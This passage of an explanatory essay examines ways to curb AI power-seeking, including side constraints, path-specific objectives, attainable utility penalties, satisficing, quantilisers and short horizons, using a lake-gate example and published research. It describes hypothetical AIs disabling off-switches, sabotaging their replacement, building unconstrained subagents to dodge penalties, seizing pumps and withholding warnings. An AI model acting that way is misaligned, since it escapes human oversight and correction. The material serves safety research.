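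A limit on the risk of each act also lets small risks add up. An AI that moves the gate 100 times, with a 0.9% chance of harm each time, complies every time but still has about a 60% chance of doing harm at least once. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a related problem for absolute moral rules in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Two acts can each carry an acceptable risk while their combined risk is too high. The authority could instead set a limit for the whole year, but the AI would then have to manage its total risk over time, which would again give it a goal.

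An AI can break a rule against interference by doing nothing. It can always obey "do not open the gate" by leaving the gate shut, but "do not interfere with the lake" is harder to obey when the AI already runs the gate. If a storm arrives while the gate is shut, keeping it shut may let the water wash away the reed beds, while opening it lowers the lake. One could say that the AI only *allows* the damage by leaving the gate shut, but that is less convincing if the authority sent its engineers home because the AI had taken over their job.

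An AI that expects such a dilemma and cares about complying in future has a reason to stop other people from putting it in that position. The authority can mostly prevent the dilemma by stating in advance which ways of running the gate count as normal and by keeping an engineer available to take over.

**Other agents can do the interfering.** The AI could write a second program that has no constraint and let it interfere with the farmers, much as an AI might use a subagent to avoid a penalty on its own power. If the constraint covers only what the AI does directly, the AI has complied. If it covers everything the AI causes, it is too broad, since the AI's water forecasts might lead the towns to change their plans. A workable rule falls between these and forbids the AI to build, instruct or knowingly help another agent to do what the AI may not do itself. Applying this rule takes judgment,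 because "knowingly help" covers cases from writing the program to answering a farmer's question about pipes. The constraint doesn't give the AI a reason to build the second program, though; that reason would have to come from some other goal.

The argument's weakest point is that most AIs do have other goals, since people rarely build an AI just to refrain from things. If the AI also has to raise money for the authority, it has reasons to acquire land, customers and influence, and the constraint stops it only where acquiring them involves touching the lake.

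Combining a preservation goal with a non-interference constraint can be worse than using either alone. Suppose the authority, to be doubly safe, tells the AI to keep the lake at today's level and also never to touch the lake. With only the preservation goal, the AI could offset the farmer's new pump by closing the gate a little. The added constraint rules out this gentlest option and pushes the AI towards controlling people, because it now has to stop the farmer to maintain the lake's level.

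The authority's constraint protects the lake, whereas Nozick's protects people. A rule against coercing, deceiving or spying on anyone would directly forbid most kinds of policing, whatever the AI's goals. It would still allow the AI to buy the whole shore lawfully.

### Taking the reward out of one route

Another approach lets the AI have its goal but gives it no credit for results it gets by influencing certain people or things. Researchers study this approach with *causal influence diagrams*, which show an agent's decision, its score and the things in between, with an arrow wherever one directly affects another. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) used these diagrams in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* to work out what an agent has an incentive to observe and what it has an incentive to control.

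For an AI with the goal of keeping the lake at today's level, part of the diagram looks like this:

decision → gate → lake level → score

decision → towns' choice about the dam → lake level → score

weather → lake level → score

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over something if changing only that thing to the value it would have had under a different action would change the agent's expected utility. In the earlier invented example, the AI's best option was to buy the land in the valley, which cut the chance of a dam from 40% to 5% and gave an expected utility of 0.865. If the AI still bought the land but the towns chose as they would have without the purchase, its expected utility would drop to 0.62, so the AI has an incentive to control the towns' choice.

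*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) restates a theorem that makes this easy to check. An AI can have a control incentive over something exactly when the diagram contains a chain of arrows from the AI's decision, through that thing, to its score. The towns' choice lies on such a chain, but the weather doesn't, because no arrow leads to it from the AI's decision. An AI under a pure constraint has no score at the end of the chain, so it has no control incentives. The test shows only whether an incentive is possible, not how strong it is.

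Farquhar and colleagues want to remove an agent's incentive to influence what they call *delicate* parts of the world. These are parts, such as people's political beliefs, that are hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm through deliberate manipulation. They do this by training the agent on a *path-specific objective*, which scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default action. The score therefore leaves out any effect, direct or indirect, that the agent's decision has on the delicate part.

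Suppose the authority treats the towns' choice as delicate and takes "only work the gate" as the default. The AI must now assume a 40% chance of a dam whatever it does:

| Action | Usual score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Only work the gate | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Buy the land | 0.865 | 0.62 |
| Build a pumping station that holds the level 60% of the time if there is a dam | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Buying the land no longer gains the AI anything, so any drawback makes it worse than leaving the land alone. The same goes for bribing the council, or for flooding the access road so that the towns lose interest. The method has removed only those reasons for acquiring power that depend on changing what the towns decide, and the AI still has reason to build the pumping station.

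The scores also fail to reward useful warnings. If the AI found that the dam would stand on unstable rock, it would get no credit for telling the towns, because a warning works by influencing their choice.

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth one point and the short way ten, but a person is standing on the short way, and the agent can barge them into a river. An ordinary agent does this and collects ten points. An agent with the path-specific objective is scored as if the person stayed on the path, so it goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

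That last detail separates this method from a penalty for change. An agent that had to keep the person on the path would have a reason to guard them, just as the agents in the Sushi world had a reason to take someone's food. The path-specific agent doesn't try to preserve the delicate part or stop others from changing it. At the lake, it would respond to whatever the towns decided without trying to hold them to an earlier decision. It also wouldn't pull anyone out of the river unless something else in its objective gave it a reason to.

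An agent that doesn't aim to change something can still change it by accident. The method therefore makes an AI safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a part to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet.

The researchers tested a case without this stability, a simulated service that recommends articles to ten types of user. Users became more interested in whatever topics they saw, and the researchers treated these preferences as delicate. Over 100 runs, systems trained with the path-specific objective changed users' preferences less than ordinary systems did, with little loss of accuracy. The preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations shifted them somewhat because of how the simulated users worked.

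The lake could be unstable in this way. Suppose an AI's task is to generate electricity from the lake's water, and its designers mark the water level as delicate, hoping the AI will leave it alone. Draining the lake earns the AI 10 points this year and none next year, while using a moderate amount of water earns 6 points each year. An ordinary AI compares the two-year totals, 10 and 12, and keeps water in the lake. The path-specific AI calculates next year's score as if it had never run the turbines, so this year's choice doesn't affect that score. It therefore compares only this year's scores, 10 and 6, and drains the lake.

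A path-specific objective and a side constraint forbid different things. A rule against interfering with the lake would stop the AI from draining it for any purpose. The path-specific objective only stops the AI from using the water level as a means, so it still allows the AI to drain the lake as a side effect. Ethicists make a similar distinction between harm that someone intends and harm that they only foresee.

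The method also needs a good deal of knowledge. Someone has to draw the diagram, decide which parts are delicate and choose the default action. If the authority chose "buy the land" as the default, the AI would plan for a 5% chance of a dam and might not bother with the pumping station. Farquhar and colleagues found that experiments alone generally can't reveal the quantities the objective requires, except for effects that appear after a single step. A simulation can reveal those quantities, but nobody has one accurate enough to show how a valley's councils would have voted.

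### What developers' rules ask of models

Companies that build language models publish rules for how the models should behave, and some of these rules explicitly distinguish a goal from a constraint.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models, contains a short list of "hard constraints", or behaviours that Claude should never engage in. According to Fortune (2026), one is giving meaningful assistance with a bioweapons attack. Anthropic thinks fixed rules are more predictable and easier to test but can work badly in unforeseen situations, and it relies on judgment for most other things.

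The hard constraints in Anthropic's constitution are side constraints in Nozick's sense, because they restrict Claude's own actions and are not goals for it to promote. Claude must never help with a bioweapons attack, but the constraint doesn't direct it to do whatever would prevent such attacks. Under the constitution, Claude should comply with the constraints now even if it can foresee that doing so will lead to someone retraining it to break one later. As the constitution is written, then, Claude belongs in the last row of the earlier table.

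Anthropic deals with risk by applying the hard constraints only to flagrant cases, in which Claude knows that it would be doing the forbidden thing or thinks it quite likely. It leaves less certain cases to Claude's overall judgment. It also points out that Claude can always satisfy every hard constraint by refusing. This is true of rules against helping with weapons, but refusing would not always satisfy a rule against disturbing a lake if Claude was already running the lake's gate, because stopping could also disturb the lake.

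Claude is also supposed to be "broadly safe", which Lawfare summarizes as not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI during the current phase of development. This too is a limit on Claude's own acts, not a duty to defend human oversight against everyone else. But Anthropic also wants Claude to care about the world, and power could help an AI achieve the goals that come with caring about it. The argument's fourth premise therefore fails for Claude, and whether Claude seeks power depends largely on how firmly the limits hold.

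In ordinary situations, an AI that rules out forbidden acts at each choice behaves just like one that minimizes its own violations over time. We therefore can't tell from good behaviour in those situations which of the two a model has learned in training. They behave differently only in unusual cases, such as under a threat of retraining.

OpenAI tries to limit the goals themselves. Under the heading "No other objectives", OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows a model to pursue only the goals that follow from its instructions and from the Spec. It must not adopt other goals as ends in themselves, such as preserving itself, accumulating computing power or other resources, or enforcing laws or morality. An AI at the lake that followed this rule wouldn't decide on its own to protect the lake from farmers.

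In an article about the Spec, OpenAI says it does not let models choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, partly because OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

This rule restricts an AI less when the protective goal comes from its instructions. If the water authority tells a model to keep the lake at today's level, that goal is legitimate under the Spec. The model would buy the land in the valley only as a means to that goal, and a ban on pursuing resources as an end in itself doesn't cover this. The Spec's separate rules on staying within an agreed scope when working autonomously would have to prevent the purchase, and they depend on somebody having set a suitable scope.

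Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to guide model development from 2027 and keep humans in meaningful control. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the code bans certain actions outright.

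A ban works as a side constraint if the model must fail at its task rather than carry out the banned action. "Keep humans in control" could be such a constraint, but it could also be a goal, and a model with that goal would behave very differently. It would have reason to watch other companies' AIs, and to stay switched on if it thought people would lose control without it. A rule that the model must always accept being switched off, even if it expects a worse AI to replace it, would settle the question of shutdown in favour of the constraint.

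## Can an AI be penalised for gaining power?

Developers could leave the AI's goal unchanged and penalise it for any power it gains while pursuing that goal. An AI told to keep a lake at today's level would still prefer a steady lake, but it would lose points for buying up the valley. The hard part is measuring power without listing everything that might provide it.

Alex Turner proposed a way to do this in 2018, called *attainable utility preservation* (AUP). An agent's *attainable utility* for a goal is how well it could do if it pursued that goal from now on. Designers choose some *auxiliary goals*, which the agent doesn't have to pursue, and subtract a penalty whenever an action changes how well the agent could pursue them. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the agent's reward as

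R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the reward for the task, and ∅ is the *no-op*, the action of doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as it could. The vertical bars mean that gains and losses both count. λ sets the weight of the penalty, and dividing by SCALE stops the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

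Suppose the water authority gives the AI two auxiliary goals, irrigating fields and generating electricity. The AI has three options this week, with these invented values:

| Action | Task reward | Irrigation it could achieve | Electricity it could generate | PENALTY / SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Adjust the gate | 0.5 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 0.2 / 10 = 0.02 |
| Take over the towns' pumping station | 0.8 | 7 | 9 | 6 / 10 = 0.6 |

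Without a penalty, the AI takes over the station. If λ is 1, taking over the station is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and adjusting the gate is worth 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48, so the AI adjusts the gate. If λ is 0.5, taking over the station is worth 0.5 and adjusting the gate is worth 0.49, so the AI takes over the station.

The penalty applies because whoever controls the pumps could irrigate more fields and generate more electricity. It applies even though the takeover has not harmed anything directly, the pumps may run exactly as before, and the AI has no plans to irrigate or generate anything. The designers didn't need to think of pumping stations when they chose the auxiliary goals. Because of instrumental convergence, a few arbitrary goals may be enough to detect a gain in resources.

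Despite its name, AUP gives the AI no reason to defend its abilities against people. If the authority cuts the AI's budget, the AI would lose the money even if it did nothing, so AUP doesn't penalise it for accepting the cut but does penalise it for fighting the cut. But AUP gives the AI no reason to surrender power it already has. If the AI already ran the station, handing the station back would lower the two values from 7 and 9 to 4 and 6, for a penalty of 6/16.

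### The off-switch experiments

An agent that is switched off can't pursue any auxiliary goal. So if doing nothing leads to shutdown, disabling the off-switch raises the agent's attainable utility for every auxiliary goal, and a penalty that covers only losses doesn't discourage this.

Turner and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where the agent gets one point for reaching a goal square, but shuts down after two steps unless it disables a switch. The best behaviour is to leave the switch alone and miss the goal. Agents with the full AUP penalty did so, while agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch.

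Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern with the inaction baseline, for both relative reachability and attainable utility. The agent disabled the switch when the penalty covered only decreases, but not when it covered all changes. The pattern didn't hold in another gridworld, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. They also warned that a penalty on all changes can hinder desirable ones.

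The penalty has to be based on a comparison with doing nothing over a long enough period. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, worth one point per step, with a discount factor of 0.996. An agent that disables its off switch now can expect 250 points. If it does nothing now, it could still disable the switch at the next step and expect 249, so the penalty is one point before scaling. If the comparison instead assumes that the agent keeps doing nothing until it shuts down, the penalty is close to 250.

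In Turner and colleagues' experiments, an agent that looked only one step ahead disabled the switch. The version that looked up to nine steps ahead achieved the best outcome in all five gridworlds. It used 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals and had a perfect model of each world.

Penalising power gains is harder when an AI has an open-ended preservation goal. Suppose the authority plans to replace the AI in three years, and the penalty is calculated only one year ahead. The AI will still be running in a year whether or not it sabotages the plan today, and if it waits, it could sabotage the plan then. Sabotaging the plan today therefore hardly changes the AI's attainable utilities, so the penalty is small, even though the lake's fate over many later years may depend on that sabotage.

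### From small grids to SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. Its cells follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which a small disturbance can spread far. The agent earned points for building grey patterns or removing red ones. The researchers also measured how much it disturbed green patterns, which did not affect the task reward.

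The experiments used a single auxiliary goal with no obvious meaning. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The table compares the trained AUP agents with agents that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
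|---|---|---|
| Build patterns in a static world | 28% | Higher |
| The same, with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns in a static world | About 75% | About the same |

The researchers also trained agents with a penalty for any difference from the starting state, which is close to giving them the goal "keep it as it is today". On two of the static tasks, these agents disturbed the green cells less than the AUP agents, but they earned less reward on all the tasks. When new cells kept appearing, they wandered erratically and usually earned nothing.

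These results are encouraging about side effects, but the researchers tested agents on the same levels used in training. Performance was also sensitive to the settings. Raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agents more cautious, and raising it further made them stop moving. Using more than two auxiliary goals worked poorly, which surprised the researchers. The experiments provide less evidence about power, because they measured damage to green cells and gave the agents no off-switch to disable or people to dominate.

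Turner developed the method further in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. Overman and Bayati adapt AUP to penalise language-model agents, replacing attainable utilities with the overseers' scores. Their penalty restrains an agent from gaining power only if those scores reflect such gains.

### Power that the penalty misses

Turner originally expected AUP to penalise an agent about as much for building a powerful successor as for becoming powerful itself. Stuart Armstrong gives a counterexample in *Appendix*, a post on how a *subagent* (a second agent that the first one builds) could get powerful. It is set in a very long corridor, where the agent gets a reward when any robot stands on a blue button at the far end. Teleporters line the corridor, and a robot that reaches one can go anywhere from then on. The only auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that nobody can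 reach without teleporting, so the penalty in effect measures how soon the agent could get to a teleporter.

The agent starts two moves from a teleporter. If the penalty is large enough, it zigzags down the corridor to stay exactly two moves from the nearest one. But if materials are nearby, it can instead build a subagent without changing its own distance from a teleporter. It then does nothing forever, which is never penalised, while the subagent teleports to the blue button.

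Similarly, the AI at the lake could write a program that seizes the pumping station and takes no orders from the AI. A penalty based on what the AI itself could achieve wouldn't count the program's power. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong shows that looking further ahead when calculating the penalty doesn't necessarily help. An AI can design such a program to keep the AI's abilities unchanged in the hypothetical cases used to calculate the penalty, and to act freely otherwise.

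The inaction baseline constrains the subagent more, but it can also give the agent a reason to build a subagent that it can't control. If the agent could command the subagent, the subagent's abilities would count as the agent's own, and the agent would be penalised for gaining power.

An agent can avoid the penalty without a subagent by limiting its own future choices. In one of Armstrong's gridworlds, a robot is not allowed to get too close to a red button, because it could then press the button more easily. If the robot first makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can walk straight past the button.

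This matters especially for preservation goals, which may require a very narrow kind of power. Suppose the AI takes over the pumping station and permanently locks the controls so that the pumps can only hold the lake at today's level. It can't irrigate more fields or generate more electricity than before, so the penalty may be close to zero, even though the towns have lost control of their pumps.

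One commenter on Armstrong's post called this the main open challenge in measuring impact, and thought a better formal definition of the agent's own power might solve it. Adding more auxiliary goals could also help, because the agent would have to keep its ability to achieve all of them steady at once. Armstrong agrees that this adds many constraints, but replies that a capable AI could satisfy more of them than he could by hand. The AI would also only need to reduce the penalty, not eliminate it. Armstrong worked these cases out on paper, so they show what the penalty allows but not how often a trained system would find such a route.

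Turner later suggested using the agent's own task as the only auxiliary goal. This would penalise the AI for taking the locked pumps, because they would make it better able to keep the lake steady. But everything useful that an AI with a pure preservation goal does makes success more likely, so a penalty heavy enough to stop it from taking the pumps might also stop it from working the gate. This version of AUP also loses the protection against side effects that unrelated auxiliary goals provide.

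### What doing nothing means

AUP's penalty also depends on what would happen if the AI did nothing (the no-op). Suppose the AI's control of the gate renews automatically each year. AUP then doesn't penalise the AI for keeping control, because it would keep control by doing nothing. If control instead lapses unless the authority votes to renew it, lobbying for renewal counts as a gain in power. The authority can therefore make AUP safer by having the AI's powers expire by default, but then the AI may stop looking after the gate if people forget to vote.

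A critic of the 2018 proposal raised a more serious problem, which is that the AI might not warn people of a disaster. Suppose the lake's embankment is about to burst and destroy the gate and most of the AI's equipment. Engineers can save the embankment, but only if the AI warns them. If the AI does nothing, its attainable irrigation and electricity fall to 1 each. If it warns them, irrigation stays at 4 and electricity at 6. The penalty for the warning is then 3 + 5 = 8, which is divided by a SCALE of 2, so when λ is 1 the AI loses four points for giving the warning, compared with 0.6 for taking over the pumping station.

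Turner replied that saving people from a catastrophe is a high-impact act, so a low-impact agent shouldn't be used for it. He suggested using such an agent as a technical adviser instead, and expected it to help with smaller disasters that didn't threaten its own operation. That is reasonable for some systems, but raising the alarm is a large part of what people would want from an AI that looks after a lake.

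The problem is hard to fix because AUP treats the flood the same way it treats an engineer about to switch the AI off. In both cases, doing nothing would leave the AI with few abilities or none, so preventing the event counts as a huge gain in power. Penalising only losses would let the AI give the warning, but it would also let the AI disable the off-switch.

### Protecting people's power instead

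Most people care about whether they can still get what they want, and the AI's own abilities are only a stand-in for that. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP protects the agent's own options, and the paper itself puts a limit on harm to a recipient first. If the AI at the lake jammed the farmers' pumps beyond repair, the farmers would lose their water, but the AI's own attainable utilities might hardly change.

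Turner has also proposed a condition that refers to people directly, called *non-obstruction*. Let *S* be a set of goals that people might have, and let V(P) be how well they would achieve goal P if they pursued it. The AI is non-obstructive if

V(P | AI on) ≥ V(P | AI off) for every P in S.

In other words, switching the AI on doesn't leave people worse off, whichever of these goals they turn out to have. Suppose the towns would have a 60% chance of getting their dam with the AI off, and a 5% chance once the AI has bought the land. If getting the dam is one of the goals in *S*, the purchase obstructs them. This holds even if the towns don't currently want a dam, because they might change their minds.

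Non-obstruction doesn't give the AI a general duty to police people. If a landowner would cut off the farmers' water whether the AI was on or off, the AI can do nothing and still meet the condition. But the condition doesn't limit the AI's power. An AI that controlled every gate in the valley would meet it by reliably opening them on request. The condition would also be hard to satisfy for everyone at once, since helping the farmers keep their water may leave the landowner worse off.

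In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) analysed non-obstruction alongside *shutdown instructability*, a formal version of the requirement that an AI follow its overseer's instructions without improperly influencing them. They proved that shutdown instructability implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user.

Other researchers want AIs to have the goal of increasing human power. Heitzig and Potham, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), define a person's power as the ability to attain a wide variety of goals. They combine this across people and over time, and have the AI "softly" maximise the total, which means favouring better actions without always choosing the best. On their analysis, such an AI would adapt to human limitations, for example by offering people many options but not an overwhelming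 number.

Heitzig and Potham also list less welcome possibilities. The AI might manipulate people's beliefs, refuse to let people pause or destroy it, shift power from some people to others, or widen the gap in power between individuals and AIs. They are unsure whether to call these effects undesirable, since the effects would occur only when they increased total human power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) likewise calls it debatable whether a power-seeking robot is a problem if human power grows along with the robot's.

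That depends on the measure of human power being right. If it is wrong, people need to be able to stop and correct the AI, but this is one of the abilities the AI might trade away for a higher total.

An AI with the goal of keeping human power from falling has a preservation goal in the full sense. It is trying to preserve what people are able to do, and other people's actions are among the main things that can reduce it. Suppose the AI measures human power by adding up everyone's power, and a landowner plans to divert a river. The diversion would raise the landowner's power by 5 and lower that of each of 200 farmers by 0.1, so the total would fall by 15. The AI therefore has reason to stop the diversion, and to find out about such plans early.

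This goal restrains the AI in a way that "keep the lake at today's level" does not, because policing also takes power from people. If monitoring everyone in the valley reduced each of the 201 people's power by 0.1, the total would fall by 20.1. The AI wouldn't monitor people to prevent one diversion, but it would to prevent two, which would lower the total by 30. So the AI's reason to police people grows with the number of threats it expects, and it may also have reason to make sure nobody can switch it off while the threats last.

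Developers could avoid this by making human power a constraint on the AI instead of a goal, but the farmers would then have to stop the diversion themselves.

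## Do modest targets, deadlines or limited effort remove the incentive?

People could ask the AI for less instead of penalising power. If the goal is small enough or ends soon enough, extra power should at some point stop being useful.

Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that a small goal doesn't necessarily remove an AI's incentive to acquire power. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, it can always do better by becoming more certain of the count than by stopping. It could keep building instruments to check its work for as long as it had materials. Bostrom called this *infrastructure profusion*.

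An AI with a modest goal may keep working to make success more certain. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, call this "entrenchment" and trace it to three assumptions: the AI maximises expected utility, never completely rules out anything that could be true, and gets utility only for reaching its goal. Under these assumptions, even a tiny chance of failure is always worth reducing. Asking for exactly a thousand paperclips rather than at least a thousand would stop the AI from making spares, but it might still count and recount the ones it had.

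The argument is stronger for preservation goals. Once an AI has made a fixed number of paperclips, the only remaining risk is that it miscounted. An AI that must preserve a lake for 50 years can be sure that the lake is full today, but something might still ruin it during that time.

Bostrom used *domesticity* to mean giving an AI modest ambitions and limiting what it tries to affect. An AI that only answers questions is one example. He warned that the goal of answering correctly isn't modest enough, since an AI could seize computers to become more certain of its answer. It would also need the goal of having little impact beyond giving the answer, which raises the same difficulties as impact penalties.

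### When more control stops paying

In the earlier calculation, a 2% yearly risk of ruin gave the lake a 36% chance of surviving 50 years. If the water authority asks for a 60% chance, the AI only has to halve the yearly risk to 1%. If it asks for 95%, the AI has to cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, a twentieth of the original.

Penalizing effort can make even an AI that wants the highest possible chance of survival stop reducing risk at some point. Suppose certain survival is worth 100 points, and the AI loses five points each time it halves the yearly risk.

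| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 50 years | Points gained by the last halving | Score after paying for effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | – | 36 |
| 1% | 61% | 24 | 56 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 17 | 68 |
| 0.25% | 88% | 10 | 73 |
| 0.125% | 94% | 6 | 74 |
| 0.0625% | 97% | 3 | 72 |

The AI stops after four halvings because a fifth would lose it five points and gain it only three. This violates Goldstein and Robinson's third assumption, since the AI's utility now depends on something besides success.

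Where the AI stops depends on the length of the period and the effort penalty for each halving. Over 100 years, the same AI would make a fifth halving. If the penalty were one point instead of five, it would make six halvings over 50 years. A more capable AI presumably needs less effort for each halving, so a penalty that restrains today's system may not restrain its successor.

A penalty on effort also limits how much the AI does, but not which kinds of action it takes. If building a basin to catch chemical spills carries a penalty of five points, and locking the farmers' pumps would reduce the risk just as much for a penalty of two, the AI locks the pumps. The authority would have to add a separate penalty for harming the farmers.

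### Settling for good enough

A *satisficer* accepts any plan that reaches a set level, rather than looking for the best one. If that level is a 60% chance that the lake survives, an AI at the lake has several acceptable plans. On the earlier figures, buffers and an agreement with the towns would give the lake a 78% chance, complete control of the valley 61%, and the two plans combined 90%.

A satisficer has no reason to prefer the peaceful plan, because all three are good enough. The modest target does help, since a target of 85% would rule out the peaceful plan and leave only the one that includes taking control. But the AI's behaviour depends on which acceptable plan it finds first. Bostrom made a similar point about an AI that wants a 95% chance of making a million paperclips. The first plan it thinks of might be to do whatever makes success most likely, and once it confirms that this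 gives at least 95%, it has no reason to keep looking.

A satisficer might also turn itself into a maximiser. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a maximiser's expected score on a goal is always at least as high as a satisficer's. For an AI that can rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser may be the easiest way to reach its target.

A commenter on the post gives the example of Sally, a satisficer who is content with an expected nine paperclips. On a game show, she gets eight if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, she can accept nine or turn them down and get ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. If she first rewrites herself to take the best offer, she expects nine, which meets her target.

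The example works because Sally chooses one move at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy at the start, she would plan to refuse the nine paperclips and wouldn't need to rewrite herself, but she would still act like a maximiser. Other commenters suggest capping the utility function at nine paperclips. An agent with that function gains nothing from a tenth paperclip, but it still maximises the chance of having nine, so Bostrom's argument applies again.

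The argument is also weak when the satisficer already has an acceptable plan. An AI with a 78% chance of keeping the lake and a target of 60% gains nothing by rewriting itself. If its chance later fell to 50%, it would have to look for a new plan. Armstrong considers requiring that the expected score never fall below the target in future, but objects that an AI could then blind itself or switch itself off. The AI at the lake could stop reading the gauges so that no bad news would lower its estimate.

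### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantiliser* as a more exact version of satisficing. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea. Designers start from a *base distribution*, such as the plans people would choose, weighted by how likely people are to choose them. The AI ranks these plans by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, so with *q* = 0.1 it picks from the best tenth.

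Selecting from the top fraction makes any plan at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If D(a) is the probability of plan *a* in the base distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser, and c(a) a cost that is never negative, then

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

The expected cost of a 0.1-quantiliser is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution. This holds for every such cost, including ones the designers never thought of.

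In the lake example, suppose that 50% of the plans engineers would propose leave the yearly risk at 2%, 40% halve it, and 9.99% use the cheaper protective measures. The remaining one plan in 10,000 adds a takeover of the valley.

| How the AI chooses | Lake's chance of surviving 50 years | Probability that the AI takes over the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates the engineers (*q* = 1) | 50% | 0.01% |
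| *q* = 0.1 | 78% | 0.1% |
| *q* = 0.01 | 78% | 1% |
| Picks the best plan | 90% | 100% |

With these figures, a 0.1-quantiliser gets most of the benefit at little risk. Reducing *q* to 0.01 makes a takeover ten times as likely and raises the lake's chance by only about a tenth of a percentage point. But a quantiliser gives up the 90% that a maximiser could reach, and it can never use a plan that has zero probability in the base distribution, however good and harmless.

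Quantilisation also addresses the worry that an AI would build a maximiser. If handing the job to a maximiser is very unlikely under the base distribution, a quantiliser will rarely do it, even though doing so would raise its expected utility. This is less reassuring if the engineers often hand such jobs to powerful AI agents.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple from a heap. If only one apple is rotten, a random pick is very likely safe, whereas a strong search might select only bad ones. The paper also asks where a trusted distribution would come from. For a small lake, the authority might use decades of engineers' decisions. Nobody has a similar record for protecting something against much more capable opponents.

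Repetition weakens the guarantee, and MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. If the 0.1-quantiliser chose a new plan every month for 50 years, with the same 0.1% probability of a takeover each time, it would have a 45% chance of taking over the valley at least once. The authority could avoid this by having the quantiliser choose one policy for the whole period, but the quantiliser would then need a base distribution over 50-year policies.

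Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined when quantilisation works. It gives the best guaranteed performance if a plan can turn out much worse than the stated goal suggests but not much better. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee. People's choices may then look harmless on average because a few huge benefits balance a few huge harms, and a quantiliser could keep the harms while discarding the benefits. *When to use quantilization* suggests that fully general, autonomous tasks fall into the second case because their effects can spread widely.

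Carey also tested agents on three simulated tasks, giving them a flawed score and examples of people playing. In one, a hopping robot got points for leaning forward, although the real aim was to travel. Agents that maximised the flawed score exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilisers outperformed them. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks.

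*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the theorems about what most goals would favour so that they cover quantilisers too.

Someone still has to choose *q*. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the goal an AI is trained on will always differ somewhat from what its developers want. Pursuing the goal harder may help up to a point and then do harm, and nobody can locate that point in advance. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation, but by the same argument, the authority couldn't easily tell whether *q* = 0.1 was cautious enough.

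### Deadlines

A shorter deadline can weaken the incentive without making the AI choose at random. The lake already has a 98% chance of surviving one year, so removing every risk would raise that chance by at most two percentage points. Over 50 years at the same annual risk, removing every risk would raise the chance of survival by about 64 points. An AI with a one-year goal would therefore accept far less risk to gain control of the valley.

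*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues for limiting how far ahead an AI plans rather than how strongly it optimises. Weaker optimisation would make an agent worse at everything, whereas a short planning horizon leaves its short-term performance intact. The paper describes training in which an AI never learns from outcomes beyond a fixed horizon, so that training doesn't reward elaborate long-term schemes.

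But looking after a lake requires long-term planning. An AI that cares only about this year has no reason to build an embankment that takes three years to finish. It might even wear out the pumps by December, since the lake's condition in January doesn't affect its score. If the authority gave it a new one-year goal every January, the yearly risks would still add up.

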